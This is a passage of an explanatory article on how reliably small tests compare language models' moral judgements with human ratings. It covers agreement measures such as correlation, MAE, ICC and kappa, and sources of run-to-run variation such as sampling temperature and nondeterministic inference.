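# Reliability of small tests that compare language models' moral judgements with human ratings

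## What these tests compare

A language model is a computer program that answers a written request, called a prompt, with text. People already ask these programs for moral advice, and some psychologists would like to use them in place of survey respondents, so researchers want to know whether a model judges right and wrong roughly as people do. To check, they usually ask people to rate a set of short scenarios, say from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral), and average the ratings for each scenario. They then have the model rate the same scenarios and calculate one number that measures how closely the two sets of ratings agree.

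An *item* is one scenario, action or dilemma that both people and the model judge, such as stealing a blind beggar's collection tin. Its *human mean rating* is the average rating a group of people gave it. A *run* is one independent request to the model to judge an item. Repeated runs use the same item, prompt and settings, but the answers may differ because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. The *configuration* is the combination of model version, prompt wording, answer format and sampling settings, which control that randomness. Asking for whole numbers instead of numbers with two decimal places, for example, changes the configuration.

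### The 2023 test of GPT-3.5

Much of the interest in this design goes back to a short 2023 article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They compared mean human ratings of 464 scenarios with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (version text-davinci-003). The scenarios came from five published psychology papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The correlation was r = .95, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation. For one of the five source sets, they also compared the model separately with men, women and different age groups, and every correlation was above .93.

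The result drew attention because many people had thought morality especially hard for language models, and because it seemed useful in practice. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) quoted Kurt Gray, a psychologist and co-author, who wondered whether researchers still need to question people if GPT gives the same answers. The method was also easy to copy, since anyone with access to a model could reuse the published ratings. The article itself described the finding more cautiously, as "just one anecdote".

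How Dillion and colleagues prompted the model matters for interpreting the .95. They published the prompt on a technical page, *gpt as participant*. It began with an instruction to rate actions from −4 to 4 by how unethical or ethical they are. Next came four example actions with their human ratings: pushing an amputee in front of a train (−3.78), donating a kidney to a colleague (3.51), never having learned to ride a bicycle (−0.01) and having memorised three Shakespeare plays (0.28). The new item came last, with its rating left blank for the model to fill in. GPT-3.5 had therefore seen how people use the scale before it rated each new item. The examples came from 16 items that the researchers had set aside. They write in the article that they conditioned the model on 16 scenarios, but the published prompt contains four, and elsewhere on the technical page they mention about ten, so the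 exact configuration is a little uncertain. On that page they also list one model rating per item and warn that GPT is sensitive to its settings "and even newlines".

Nobody can repeat the test on the original model, because OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, according to the company's *Deprecations*. Later researchers have had to substitute other versions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5-Turbo and wrongly described it as the model that Dillion and colleagues had used. The broad finding has still held on newer models. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 144 scenarios and 727 American raters, found correlations from .93 for a later version of GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5.

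### Correlation, standard error and significance

The *correlation*, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For each item, we multiply the human rating's difference from the average human rating by the model rating's difference from the model's average. The correlation is the sum of these products divided by the largest sum that numbers with those spreads could produce. The ten items below come from the 2023 data.

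| Set | Item | Human mean rating | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set a trap to catch and torture cats | −3.70 | −3.99 |
| A | Burned their country's flag | −1.37 | −2.45 |
| A | Solved a crossword puzzle | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| A | Helped a neighbour move a piano | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| A | Returned a lost wallet containing $1,000 | 3.55 | 3.99 |
| B | Forgave a partner's two years of cheating | 1.02 | 2.45 |
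| B | Laughed at a friend's unfunny joke | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| B | Told children to be quiet in the library | 0.57 | 2.45 |
| B | Forgot their wedding anniversary | −0.76 | −2.45 |
| B | Refused to stand for the pledge of allegiance | −1.13 | 0.45 |

In set A the products add up to 38.0 out of a possible 38.4, so r = .99. In set B they add up to 5.3 out of a possible 8.0, and r = .66. Set B is a hand-picked collection of mild cases, and five items drawn at random would usually do better. Still, the model, the prompt and the 464-item result behind both figures are the same. (The correlation also ignores level: a model that rates every item one point too harshly can still reach 1.)

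The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value if the sampling were repeated. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked people to rate sentences from −10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous). Donating a kidney to save a stranger got a mean of 9.05 from about 41 raters, with a standard error of 0.27. Another 41 people from the same population would probably give a mean within a few tenths of a point of what a very large group would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the standard 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, here from about 8.5 to 9.6. Intervals built this way contain the true value in roughly 95 of 100 repetitions. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would have required about 164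 raters per sentence.

A result is *statistically significant* when chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero, by convention less than 5% of the time. With five items, a correlation has to exceed about .88 to be significant. Set A's correlation does, but Set B's correlation of .66 does not, since two unrelated sets of five ratings would show one at least that strong more than one time in five. A significant correlation can still be too weak to be useful. With 464 items, a correlation of .10 would be significant, but a model that tracked human judgement so weakly would be useless as a stand-in for people.

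### Why the tests are often small

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on models' moral judgement and found test sets ranging from 8 medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. Of these papers, 52 compared the model with a reference standard, such as expert opinions or the judgements of paid online workers. The very large sets tend to come from templates or internet forums. Sets of a few dozen items are common when researchers want carefully worded scenarios with a reliable mean human rating for each.

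These tests are small partly because human ratings cost money and the scenarios take work to write. Schröder and colleagues used 30 of the 2023 scenarios, each in its original wording and in a version with a changed meaning. They recruited 400 people and kept 374, each of whom rated one version of all 30, giving about 11,000 human ratings. Each model gave only 600 answers, from ten runs of all 60 items. Schröder and colleagues made their changes one by one, sometimes altering a single letter, so that cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him".

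Some human comparisons are a minor part of a larger study of models. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had four computer science students rate 20 scenarios; one of them never chose "strongly endorse" and another chose it for 40% of the scenarios. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed 132 participants, but also used 20 scenarios. The sample size for a correlation across items is the number of items, not the number of participants, so it is 20 in both cases.

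Researchers can avoid the expense of collecting ratings by reusing published ones, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does with vignettes from an earlier psychology study. But even a large set of items can leave few on a given subject. Only 18 of the 464 scenarios of 2023 concern the conduct of soldiers in war, so they provide only a small test of GPT-3.5's judgements on that subject. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), Wu and Dreher compared five models with 867 people who had judged a physician's response to fraudulent billing, and obtained correlations between .75 and .95 for the physician's moral character. Each correlation rests on only four points, one for each thing the physician might do (stay silent, or report to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper). With four points, r must exceed .95 to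 be significant, and Wu and Dreher warn against treating the figures as sufficient evidence of correspondence.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Suppose a small test finds a correlation of r = .90 between a model's moral judgements and human ratings, and another team repeats it and gets a different result. The difference can come from the items, the people who rated them or the model's answers on that occasion, and reducing one source of variation may not reduce the others.

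Researchers who test a model on thirty scenarios usually want to draw conclusions about moral judgement more widely. Miller therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A different draw would give a different score. In the 2026 follow-up by Dillion and colleagues, the same four models reached correlations of .97 to .98 on 72 of the old scenarios and .89 to .95 on 72 newly written ones. Using more items reduces this uncertainty, but each one has to be written and then rated by people. The items also need to be distinct. Cho and colleagues used 68 sentences, but these were 17 actions in four grammatical versions each, so the number of items with distinct moral content is closer to 17.

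The human mean rating is an estimate. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their 2026 raters into two random halves, the two means for a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average. Recruiting more raters reduces that difference but does not remove differences between populations or surveys. For example, shaming a village elder by cutting off his beard has a human mean rating of −1.48 in the 2023 data, where it comes from a study of soldiers' conduct, and −2.94 in the survey by Schröder and colleagues. With a fixed budget, paying for more raters per item also means testing fewer items. Simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) suggest that, for comparing two models, fewer items with as many as 100 responses each can give more reproducible results than many items with a few responses each.

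The last source is *run noise*, the variation in a model's rating of one item across runs. Schröder and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten times to rate the act of a man who gave his coat to someone when it was cold. The ratings averaged 3.04 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.47, whereas the spread for most good deeds in the list was below 0.3. Nine ratings near 3.8 and one near −4 would produce these figures, in which case a researcher with one run might have recorded either. The 2023 data include almost the same item from two source papers, about finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner. GPT-3.5 rated one version 2.45 and the other 3.45. Each was rated only once, so the difference could come from the wording or from chance.

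More runs reduce only run noise, but they are the easiest improvement to make because they need no new scenarios or people. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "prediction noise", which researchers can measure by asking the same question again, from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions and which re-asking a fixed set does not reduce.

### Agreement is not moral correctness

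These tests use the mean human rating as the target, so they measure how well a model predicts what a group of people said, not whether those people were right. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so a group's judgements do not provide a ground truth, and different ways of combining them give different answers. A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the best models chose the human majority's label in 88 to 89% of cases, about the rate at which the human annotators agreed among themselves, but models and people differed in the moral grounds they selected.

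In the 2023 ratings, people rated a soldier who throws a grenade into a bunker to flush out enemies at −0.21, close to neutral, while GPT-3.5 rated him at −3.45. The test measures agreement with the human raters, so it counts this gap as the model's error, although a pacifist would say the raters were wrong.

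## Measures of agreement and what each one misses

A model can do perfectly on one measure of agreement and badly on another. For example, GPT-3.5 rated the soldier with the grenade 3.24 points below the human mean, on a scale that spans eight points. One such gap among 464 items barely changes a correlation. A test that only classified acts as good or bad would miss the gap, because both ratings are below zero.

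### Six items and three models

The table below contains made-up ratings, which keep the arithmetic short. The scale again runs from −4 to +4.

| Item | Human mean rating | Harsh model | Compressed model | Shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated a kidney to a stranger | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Returned a lost wallet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Let someone go ahead in a queue | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Interrupted a colleague | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −3 |
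| Read a partner's private messages | −2 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Kicked a dog | −3 | −4 | −1.5 | −2 |

The harsh model's ratings are all one point too low, and the compressed model's are half the size of the human ones. The shuffled model's ratings separate the good acts from the bad, but most are too extreme and the order within each group is poor. For example, it rates kicking a dog as the mildest of the three bad acts.

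In the formulas, h is an item's human mean rating, m is the model's rating of it, n is the number of items, and a bar marks an average over items. *Pearson's correlation* is the r of the previous section:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

For the shuffled model, r is 34/√(28 × 58) = .84. Dividing by the spread of each set of ratings makes r insensitive to scale as well as level, so the harsh and compressed models both get a perfect 1.00.

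*Spearman's correlation*, written ρ, is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of ratings. When no two items tie, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The shuffled model's squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 = .66. Spearman's correlation ignores level and scale too, and also any stretching of part of the scale that leaves the order intact.

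The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the gap, Σ|m − h|/n, in points on the rating scale. The *signed bias* is the average gap with its sign kept, Σ(m − h)/n, and shows whether a model is too harsh or too lenient overall. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the bias. The shuffled model rates the good acts one point too high on average and the bad ones one point too low, so its overall bias is zero.

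The *intraclass correlation for absolute agreement* (ICC) penalises differences in both level and scale. With one set of human means and one set of model ratings, it is

ICC = 2c / (v_h + v_m + b² − v_d/n)

Here c is the covariance (the numerator of the formula for r, divided by n − 1), v_h and v_m are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the human and model ratings, b is the signed bias, and v_d is the variance of the gaps m − h. For the harsh model the formula gives 11.2/12.2 = .92. Statistical software offers several versions of the ICC, and the "consistency" version ignores bias, so it would give the harsh model 1.00. If a paper reports an ICC without naming the version, readers can't tell whether it takes bias into account.

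| Measure | Harsh | Compressed | Shuffled | Ignores level? | Ignores scale? | Higher with more varied items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 1.00 | .84 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 1.00 | .66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MAE (points) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 | No | No | No |
| Signed bias (points) | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No | Yes, if good and bad items balance | No |
| ICC | .92 | .83 | .82 | No | No | Yes |

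The last column matters most for small tests, where a few items determine how varied the set is. If the harsh model rates only the three good acts, its MAE is still one point, but its ICC falls from .92 to .67 because the same error is larger compared with the differences among the remaining items.

MAE also has weaknesses. A model that answered 0 to everything would have an MAE of 2.00 on these six items, not far from the shuffled model's 1.67, and a very low MAE on a set of nearly neutral acts. An MAE of zero is also unrealistic, since even two halves of the same group of raters give slightly different means.

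### How clearly good and clearly bad items produce a high correlation

Suppose half the items in a test are clearly good, with a true rating of +3, and half are clearly bad, with a true rating of −3. For each item, the mean human rating and the model's rating differ from the true rating by independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.7. The model's ratings therefore carry no information about how people rank the good acts among themselves, or the bad acts among themselves.

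The correlation is still very high. The true ratings have a variance of 3² = 9, and the deviations add 0.7² = 0.49, so each set of ratings has a variance of 9.49. The two sets share only the difference between good and bad, which gives a covariance of 9 and a correlation of r = 9/9.49 = .95. Within each half, good or bad, the expected correlation is zero.

That .95 equals GPT-3.5's correlation in the 2023 test, which Schröder and colleagues call "striking". GPT-3.5 may have done more than tell good acts from bad, since the 464 scenarios also included mild and neutral ones, but the correlation alone is not enough to establish that. In this example, a model that gave +3 to every good act and −3 to every bad one would do even better, at r = .97, because its ratings would not vary within either group.

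A model's ratings can have a Pearson correlation of .95 with people's even if the two agree on little more than which acts are good and which are bad. Thirty acts, half good and half bad, form 435 pairs. In 225 of them, one act is good and the other bad, and the model and people almost always agree which is better. In the other 210, both acts are good or both are bad, and the model and people agree about half the time, as they would by chance. Overall, they agree on the order of about 330 pairs, or 76%. Spearman's correlation is about .75 here, well below Pearson's, because ranks ignore the size of the gap between the two groups. A large difference between the two correlations is a reason to plot the ratings and look for clusters.

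Moving the groups closer together lowers the correlation, even though the individual ratings are just as accurate. The correlation is 4/4.49 = .89 with true ratings of +2 and −2, and 1/1.49 = .67 with +1 and −1. The MAE stays at about 0.79 points in all three cases. So if one team reports .95 on torture and kidney donation and another reports .67 on rudeness and small favours, the same model may have performed equally well on both tests.

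### High correlations alongside gaps on most items

In a study in *Scientific Reports*, communication researcher Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the ratings of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (the GPT-3.5 version from the 2023 test) and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings correlated highly with the human ones but differed from them clearly and meaningfully in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower.

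A correlation can easily miss this pattern. If a model's ratings run from −4 to +4 where people's run from −3 to +3, the order and the relative distances can be identical, and r is then 1. The signed bias over all items would also miss it if the errors on good and bad acts cancelled, as they do for the shuffled model. MAE or an ICC for absolute agreement would show that the ratings differed, and separate biases for good, neutral and bad acts would show how. The count of 52 items with a gap is a poor guide to how large the gaps are, because the average of many people's ratings is fairly precise and a test can therefore detect even a modest gap.

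The models also used few distinct ratings. One gave only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. With nine scores for 60 situations, at least seven situations must share a score, so the model doesn't rank them against each other. GPT-3.5's ratings in the 2023 data look similar, with only five different values for the ten items listed in the previous section, which have ten different human means. Some of this contrast arises because an average over hundreds of people can take almost any value, while single answers tend to cluster on a few numbers. The ties still matter to a psychologist who wants to choose two scenarios that differ slightly in severity, because a model that gives both the same score can't distinguish them.

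### Good, bad and contested items

The remedy is to report the correlation within the good items and within the bad items, as well as over the whole set. The shuffled model has an overall r of .84, but its r within each group is −.50.

Contested items should be grouped separately, but a mean human rating near zero does not identify them. Solving a crossword puzzle has a mean near zero because nearly everyone rates it as neutral. If half the raters gave an act +3 and the other half −3, its mean would also be zero, and a model answering 0 would match the mean but none of the raters. To identify contested items, researchers therefore need the spread of the individual ratings, or the share of people who found the act acceptable.

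Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the share of human judgements that called a behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did. They took 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and collected 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then took the absolute difference between the two shares. This gap averaged .25 for the best single models and .22 for a panel that pooled several models. It was small when people were nearly unanimous, but rose to about .34 for the GPT models and .30 for the panel when people split almost evenly.

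Some of that rise is built into the measure. A model that always sided with the majority would have a gap of .05 where 95% of people agree and .45 where 55% do. But Russo and colleagues found that on the most divided dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Averaging over all 1,618 dilemmas partly hides this pattern, and could hide it completely in a test with only a few contested items.

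Splitting the items into groups makes each correlation less reliable because it is based on fewer items. A correlation over 30 items is statistically significant when it exceeds about .36, but if the items are split into three groups of ten, the threshold within each group rises to about .63. The items within a group also resemble one another more, so errors in the human means make up more of the variation, which lowers the correlation expected from even a good model. A correlation of .30 among ten bad acts could mean that the model misses real distinctions or that the raters barely made any, or it could be due to chance.

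Researchers can recover part of the lost sample by subtracting each group's average from its ratings and calculating one correlation over all the items. This removes the difference in average rating between good and bad acts. For the shuffled model, the pooled correlation is again −.50. This method assumes that the relation is roughly the same in every group, so researchers using it alone would miss a model that orders bad acts well and good acts badly. Reporting the MAE and signed bias for each group also helps, because both can be interpreted even when the items in a group vary little.

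### Single answers and averages

Averaging before comparing can greatly raise a correlation. The clearest figures come from outside moral judgement, in Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, which studied personality-like traits such as how guarded, deferential or wordy a model's replies are. The 25 models produced 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them. Three of the models also acted as judges and between them rated all 2,500 replies on the same traits, though none rated replies from its own developer's models.

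Over the 300 single replies, the correlation between human and machine ratings ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness. Contreras then averaged the same ratings for each model and correlated the human and machine averages across the 25 models. These correlations were higher, ranging from .38 for deference to .78 for guardedness. Each reply had only about three human ratings, whereas a model's average typically used 37, so averaging largely cancelled out individual raters' quirks and the peculiarities of single replies.

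Averaging scores over several replies can greatly raise the correlation between two raters, even if neither gets better at judging a single reply. Suppose two raters score replies from many models. Real differences between the models contribute a variance of 1 to both raters' scores, and each score also contains independent noise with a variance of 3. The correlation over single replies is 1/(1 + 3) = .25. If both raters score 12 replies per model and average them, the noise variance falls to 3/12 = 0.25, and the correlation rises to 1/1.25 = .80.

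Agreement also depends on how varied the items are. Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of the machine judges' scores, and warns that this wider range raises the agreement figures. For guardedness, the correlation between model averages was .78 on those replies but .63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500. The range probably does not explain the whole difference, because in the second comparison people and machines also scored partly different replies.

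Moral-judgement tests compare a model with average human ratings, so a high correlation is weak evidence of how well the model predicts one person's ratings. In the earlier example with two groups at +3 and −3, if individual raters scatter around each item's human mean with a standard deviation of 2, the model correlates .95 with the means but only about .80 with one person's ratings. The first figure suits a researcher who wants to replace survey averages, and the second suits someone building a system to predict what a particular user will find wrong.

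Averaging across items can hide a failure entirely. If a researcher reduces the six items to one average for good acts and one for bad acts, the shuffled model puts the two averages in the same order as the human raters do, and the averages no longer show the model's poor ordering within each group.

### Verdicts and Cohen's kappa

Many tests ask for a verdict, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", instead of a number. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which the two verdicts match, but some matches would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

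κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Observed agreement, p_o, is the share of verdicts that match. Chance agreement, p_e, is the share that would match if each side kept its own overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is equal to chance.

For the six items, κ depends heavily on where the categories begin and end. If "wrong" means any rating below zero and everything else is "not wrong", all three models get κ = 1. With three categories, clearly good (+2 or more), clearly bad (−2 or less) and minor (anything between), the human ratings put two items in each. The harsh model matches the human category on four of the six items and puts one item in the good category, two in the minor one and three in the bad one. So p_o = .67, p_e = (2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3)/36 = .33, and κ = .50. The shuffled model also gets .50. The compressed model puts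 every item in the minor category and gets κ = 0, even though its correlation with the human ratings is 1.00.

Free-text replies add another source of disagreement, because someone has to decide what verdict, if any, each one gives. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave models dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, in one condition without telling them to judge. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted the replies into five types: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the reply gives no verdict. Two people also classified a sample of the replies to check the sorting.

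| Comparison on 59 replies | Matching verdicts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 67.8% | .588 |
| First person and GPT-4.1-mini | 47.5% | .356 |
| Second person and GPT-4.1-mini | 55.9% | .465 |

The average kappa between a person and the classifier was .411, against .588 between the two people. These figures measure agreement about what a reply means, not about who behaved badly in the dilemma. They are still a useful benchmark, because nobody should expect a classifier to reach .90 on the same five categories if two careful readers reach only .588. With 59 replies, a few labels can shift kappa noticeably. The classifier matched the second person on 33 replies (kappa .465) and the first on 28 (kappa .356), so the whole difference comes from five replies.

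Much of the disagreement arose because the classifier put 40% of replies in the "no verdict" category, whereas the two people put 15 to 19% there. The classifier probably treated cautious advice as a refusal to judge. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main text, which counts 100 replies, merging the categories into two, according to whether the reply blamed the narrator, raised human agreement from κ = .57 to .76. The classifier's agreement with people on this two-way question was .79 to .90. The classifier was thus adequate for detecting whether a reply blamed the narrator, but much less dependable for telling "no one is at fault" from "no verdict".

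Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every item belongs to one category. In the same study, two people checked whether a model's rewrites of 100 dilemmas had each changed the intended feature. One person answered yes every time and the other 98 times, so they agreed on 98% of the cases. But given how often each person said yes, they would be expected to agree 98% of the time by chance, so kappa was exactly 0. Kappa can mislead in the same way on a moral test made up almost entirely of obvious wrongs. Readers can tell when a low kappa has this cause if they are given the raw percentage of matches and the number of verdicts of each type from both the model and the human raters.

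## Why a model's moral rating changes from run to run, and by how much

A model could usually have given any of several ratings to an item, so asking again may produce a different one, but the measures in the previous section treat each rating as fixed. How much the rating varies depends on the model, the settings and the item. In ten runs on one list of thirty acts, a small OpenAI model gave some acts the same rating every time but seems to have rated another act at both ends of the scale.

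### Drawing a rating at random

A language model writes its answer one *token* at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model calculates a score, z, for every token it could write next, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_k/T)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is the *temperature*, which the researcher can usually set. Lower temperatures concentrate more of the probability on the most probable token. At a temperature of zero, the software takes that token instead of drawing one at random, which is called *greedy decoding*.

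Suppose a model rates an act in whole numbers and, at a temperature of 1, gives "3" a probability of 70%, "2" a probability of 25% and "4" a probability of 5%. Other temperatures change these probabilities as follows.

| Temperature | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 88% | 0.5% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 25% | 70% | 5% | 0.51 |
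| 2 | 32% | 54% | 14% | 0.66 |

The average moves as well. Many runs at a temperature of 1 average 2.8, whereas greedy decoding always returns 3.

Differences of about a point matter little on an eight-point scale, but larger jumps can occur. A negative rating starts with a minus sign, which is usually a separate token, so the model determines the rating's sign before its size. Sampling an unlikely token at that step can turn a rating near +4 into one near −4.

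### Variation at temperature zero

The same prompt often gives different texts even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was sent 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

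The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because it rounds away the 0.1 after the first addition, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A model adds a huge number of values for each token. A server also processes requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a researcher's result can depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

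*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the next-word probabilities at the point where two of a model's answers began to differ. Under one hardware set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word, so a small numerical change produced a different word.

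The two groups disagree about part of the explanation. Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition varies with the scheduling of parallel calculations on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab replies that the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time, and that the variation users notice comes from changes in the batch. The lab's experiment supports this. After it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) accepts this account, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that runs models on servers has begun to include the fix. However, the fix slows the model down. In one test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two versions. The fix also has to be installed on the server, so a researcher who rents access to a company's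 model can't apply it.

At temperature zero, a model's rating is most likely to change between runs for contested acts, where the two leading ratings have nearly equal probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chips and batch sizes and found that they hardly varied when they were near 0 or 1, but varied significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that gives "−4" a probability of 99% for torturing a cat will almost certainly repeat it.

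### How long reasoning amplifies a small difference

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a different word near the start can lead to a different argument and rating. For example, a model judging a white lie told to a friend may be more lenient if its reasoning begins with the friend's feelings than if it begins with honesty. Asking for only a number leaves much less room for this.

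The best measurements of run-to-run variation come from mathematics tests. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, a small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was 1.71 points for a model of similar size that answers without long reasoning. The length of the reasoning model's answer to a given problem also varied more, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, against 211 for the other model.

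The reasoning is probably only part of the cause of the gap in accuracy. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same two models had standard deviations of 1.04 and 0.83 points. Flipped answers tend to cancel out over 500 problems, but two or three of them noticeably change the score on a set of 30, and many moral tests are about that size.

### Other items in the prompt, and silent updates

Researchers often put several items in one prompt to save money, or because the human raters also saw a whole list. The model then predicts each rating from text that includes the other items and its own earlier ratings. Stealing medication may get a milder rating in a list that includes a mass killing than in a list of small favours. Repeated runs won't reveal this influence if the list is always the same, but if the researcher draws a new list for each request, it appears as variation in the item's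 rating. This variation comes from the changed prompt and so isn't run noise, but it has the same effect on a test that uses only one rating per item.

The model itself can change too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name. Ten runs on one afternoon would all use the same version and could give the same rating, while ten runs a month later could all give a different one. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to record the exact prompt, model version and settings for every test. A test that names a dated version, where the provider offers one, is easier to repeat, at least until the provider withdraws that version.

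### How large the variation is in moral tests

Cho and colleagues provide the widest set of measurements. They had each model rate ten sentences drawn at random from their 68, and repeated this 100 times with a new draw each time. Each sentence therefore received about 15 ratings from each model, alongside different sentences each time. They used greedy decoding, so nearly all the variation should come from the accompanying sentences, plus a little from rounding.

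They report a pooled within-item standard deviation of 2.49 on the scale from −10 to +10, but this figure combines moral ratings with ratings of how grammatical the same sentences were. The standard deviation, calculated from their results for each of the 30 models, is about 1.1 for the moral ratings and 3.4 for the grammaticality ratings.

| Model | Moral ratings | Grammar ratings |
|---|---|---|
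| Gemma-3 4B | 2.70 | 4.66 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.06 | 3.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25 | 2.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 1.77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.59 | 2.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.58 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 2.05 |
| All 30 models, pooled | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The last four models in the list, all released in 2026, have moral ratings that vary much less than those of the older open models above them. GPT-5.4's standard deviation of 0.50 is equivalent to 0.2 points on a scale from −4 to +4. Model size alone does not explain why the newer models vary less, since Qwen2.5 32B varied more than the smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

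Moral ratings averaged over the repeats were very stable. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in a set of scores that reflects stable differences between items rather than noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages had a reliability of 1.00, to two decimal places, in every model but one, where it was 0.99. The choice of sentences makes high reliability easier to reach, because their human mean ratings run from −9.84 for an attack on a crowd to above 9 for donating a kidney, and a point of noise hardly matters over such a range. The set also has three neutral acts, such as taking the elevator, whose human means lie between 0.39 and 1.10 in their correct grammatical form. Single model ratings with a standard deviation of 1.1 couldn't be trusted to put those three in order.

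A second large study, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025), reports a more general kind of consistency. Fifteen models rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with nine statements about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Five statements concern making sacrifices to help strangers, and four concern harming some people to save more. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of six wordings, at a temperature of 0.5 and after writing out its reasoning. The researchers classified 25 of the 30 results (one per model for each group of statements) as a consistent moral preference and discarded the other five.

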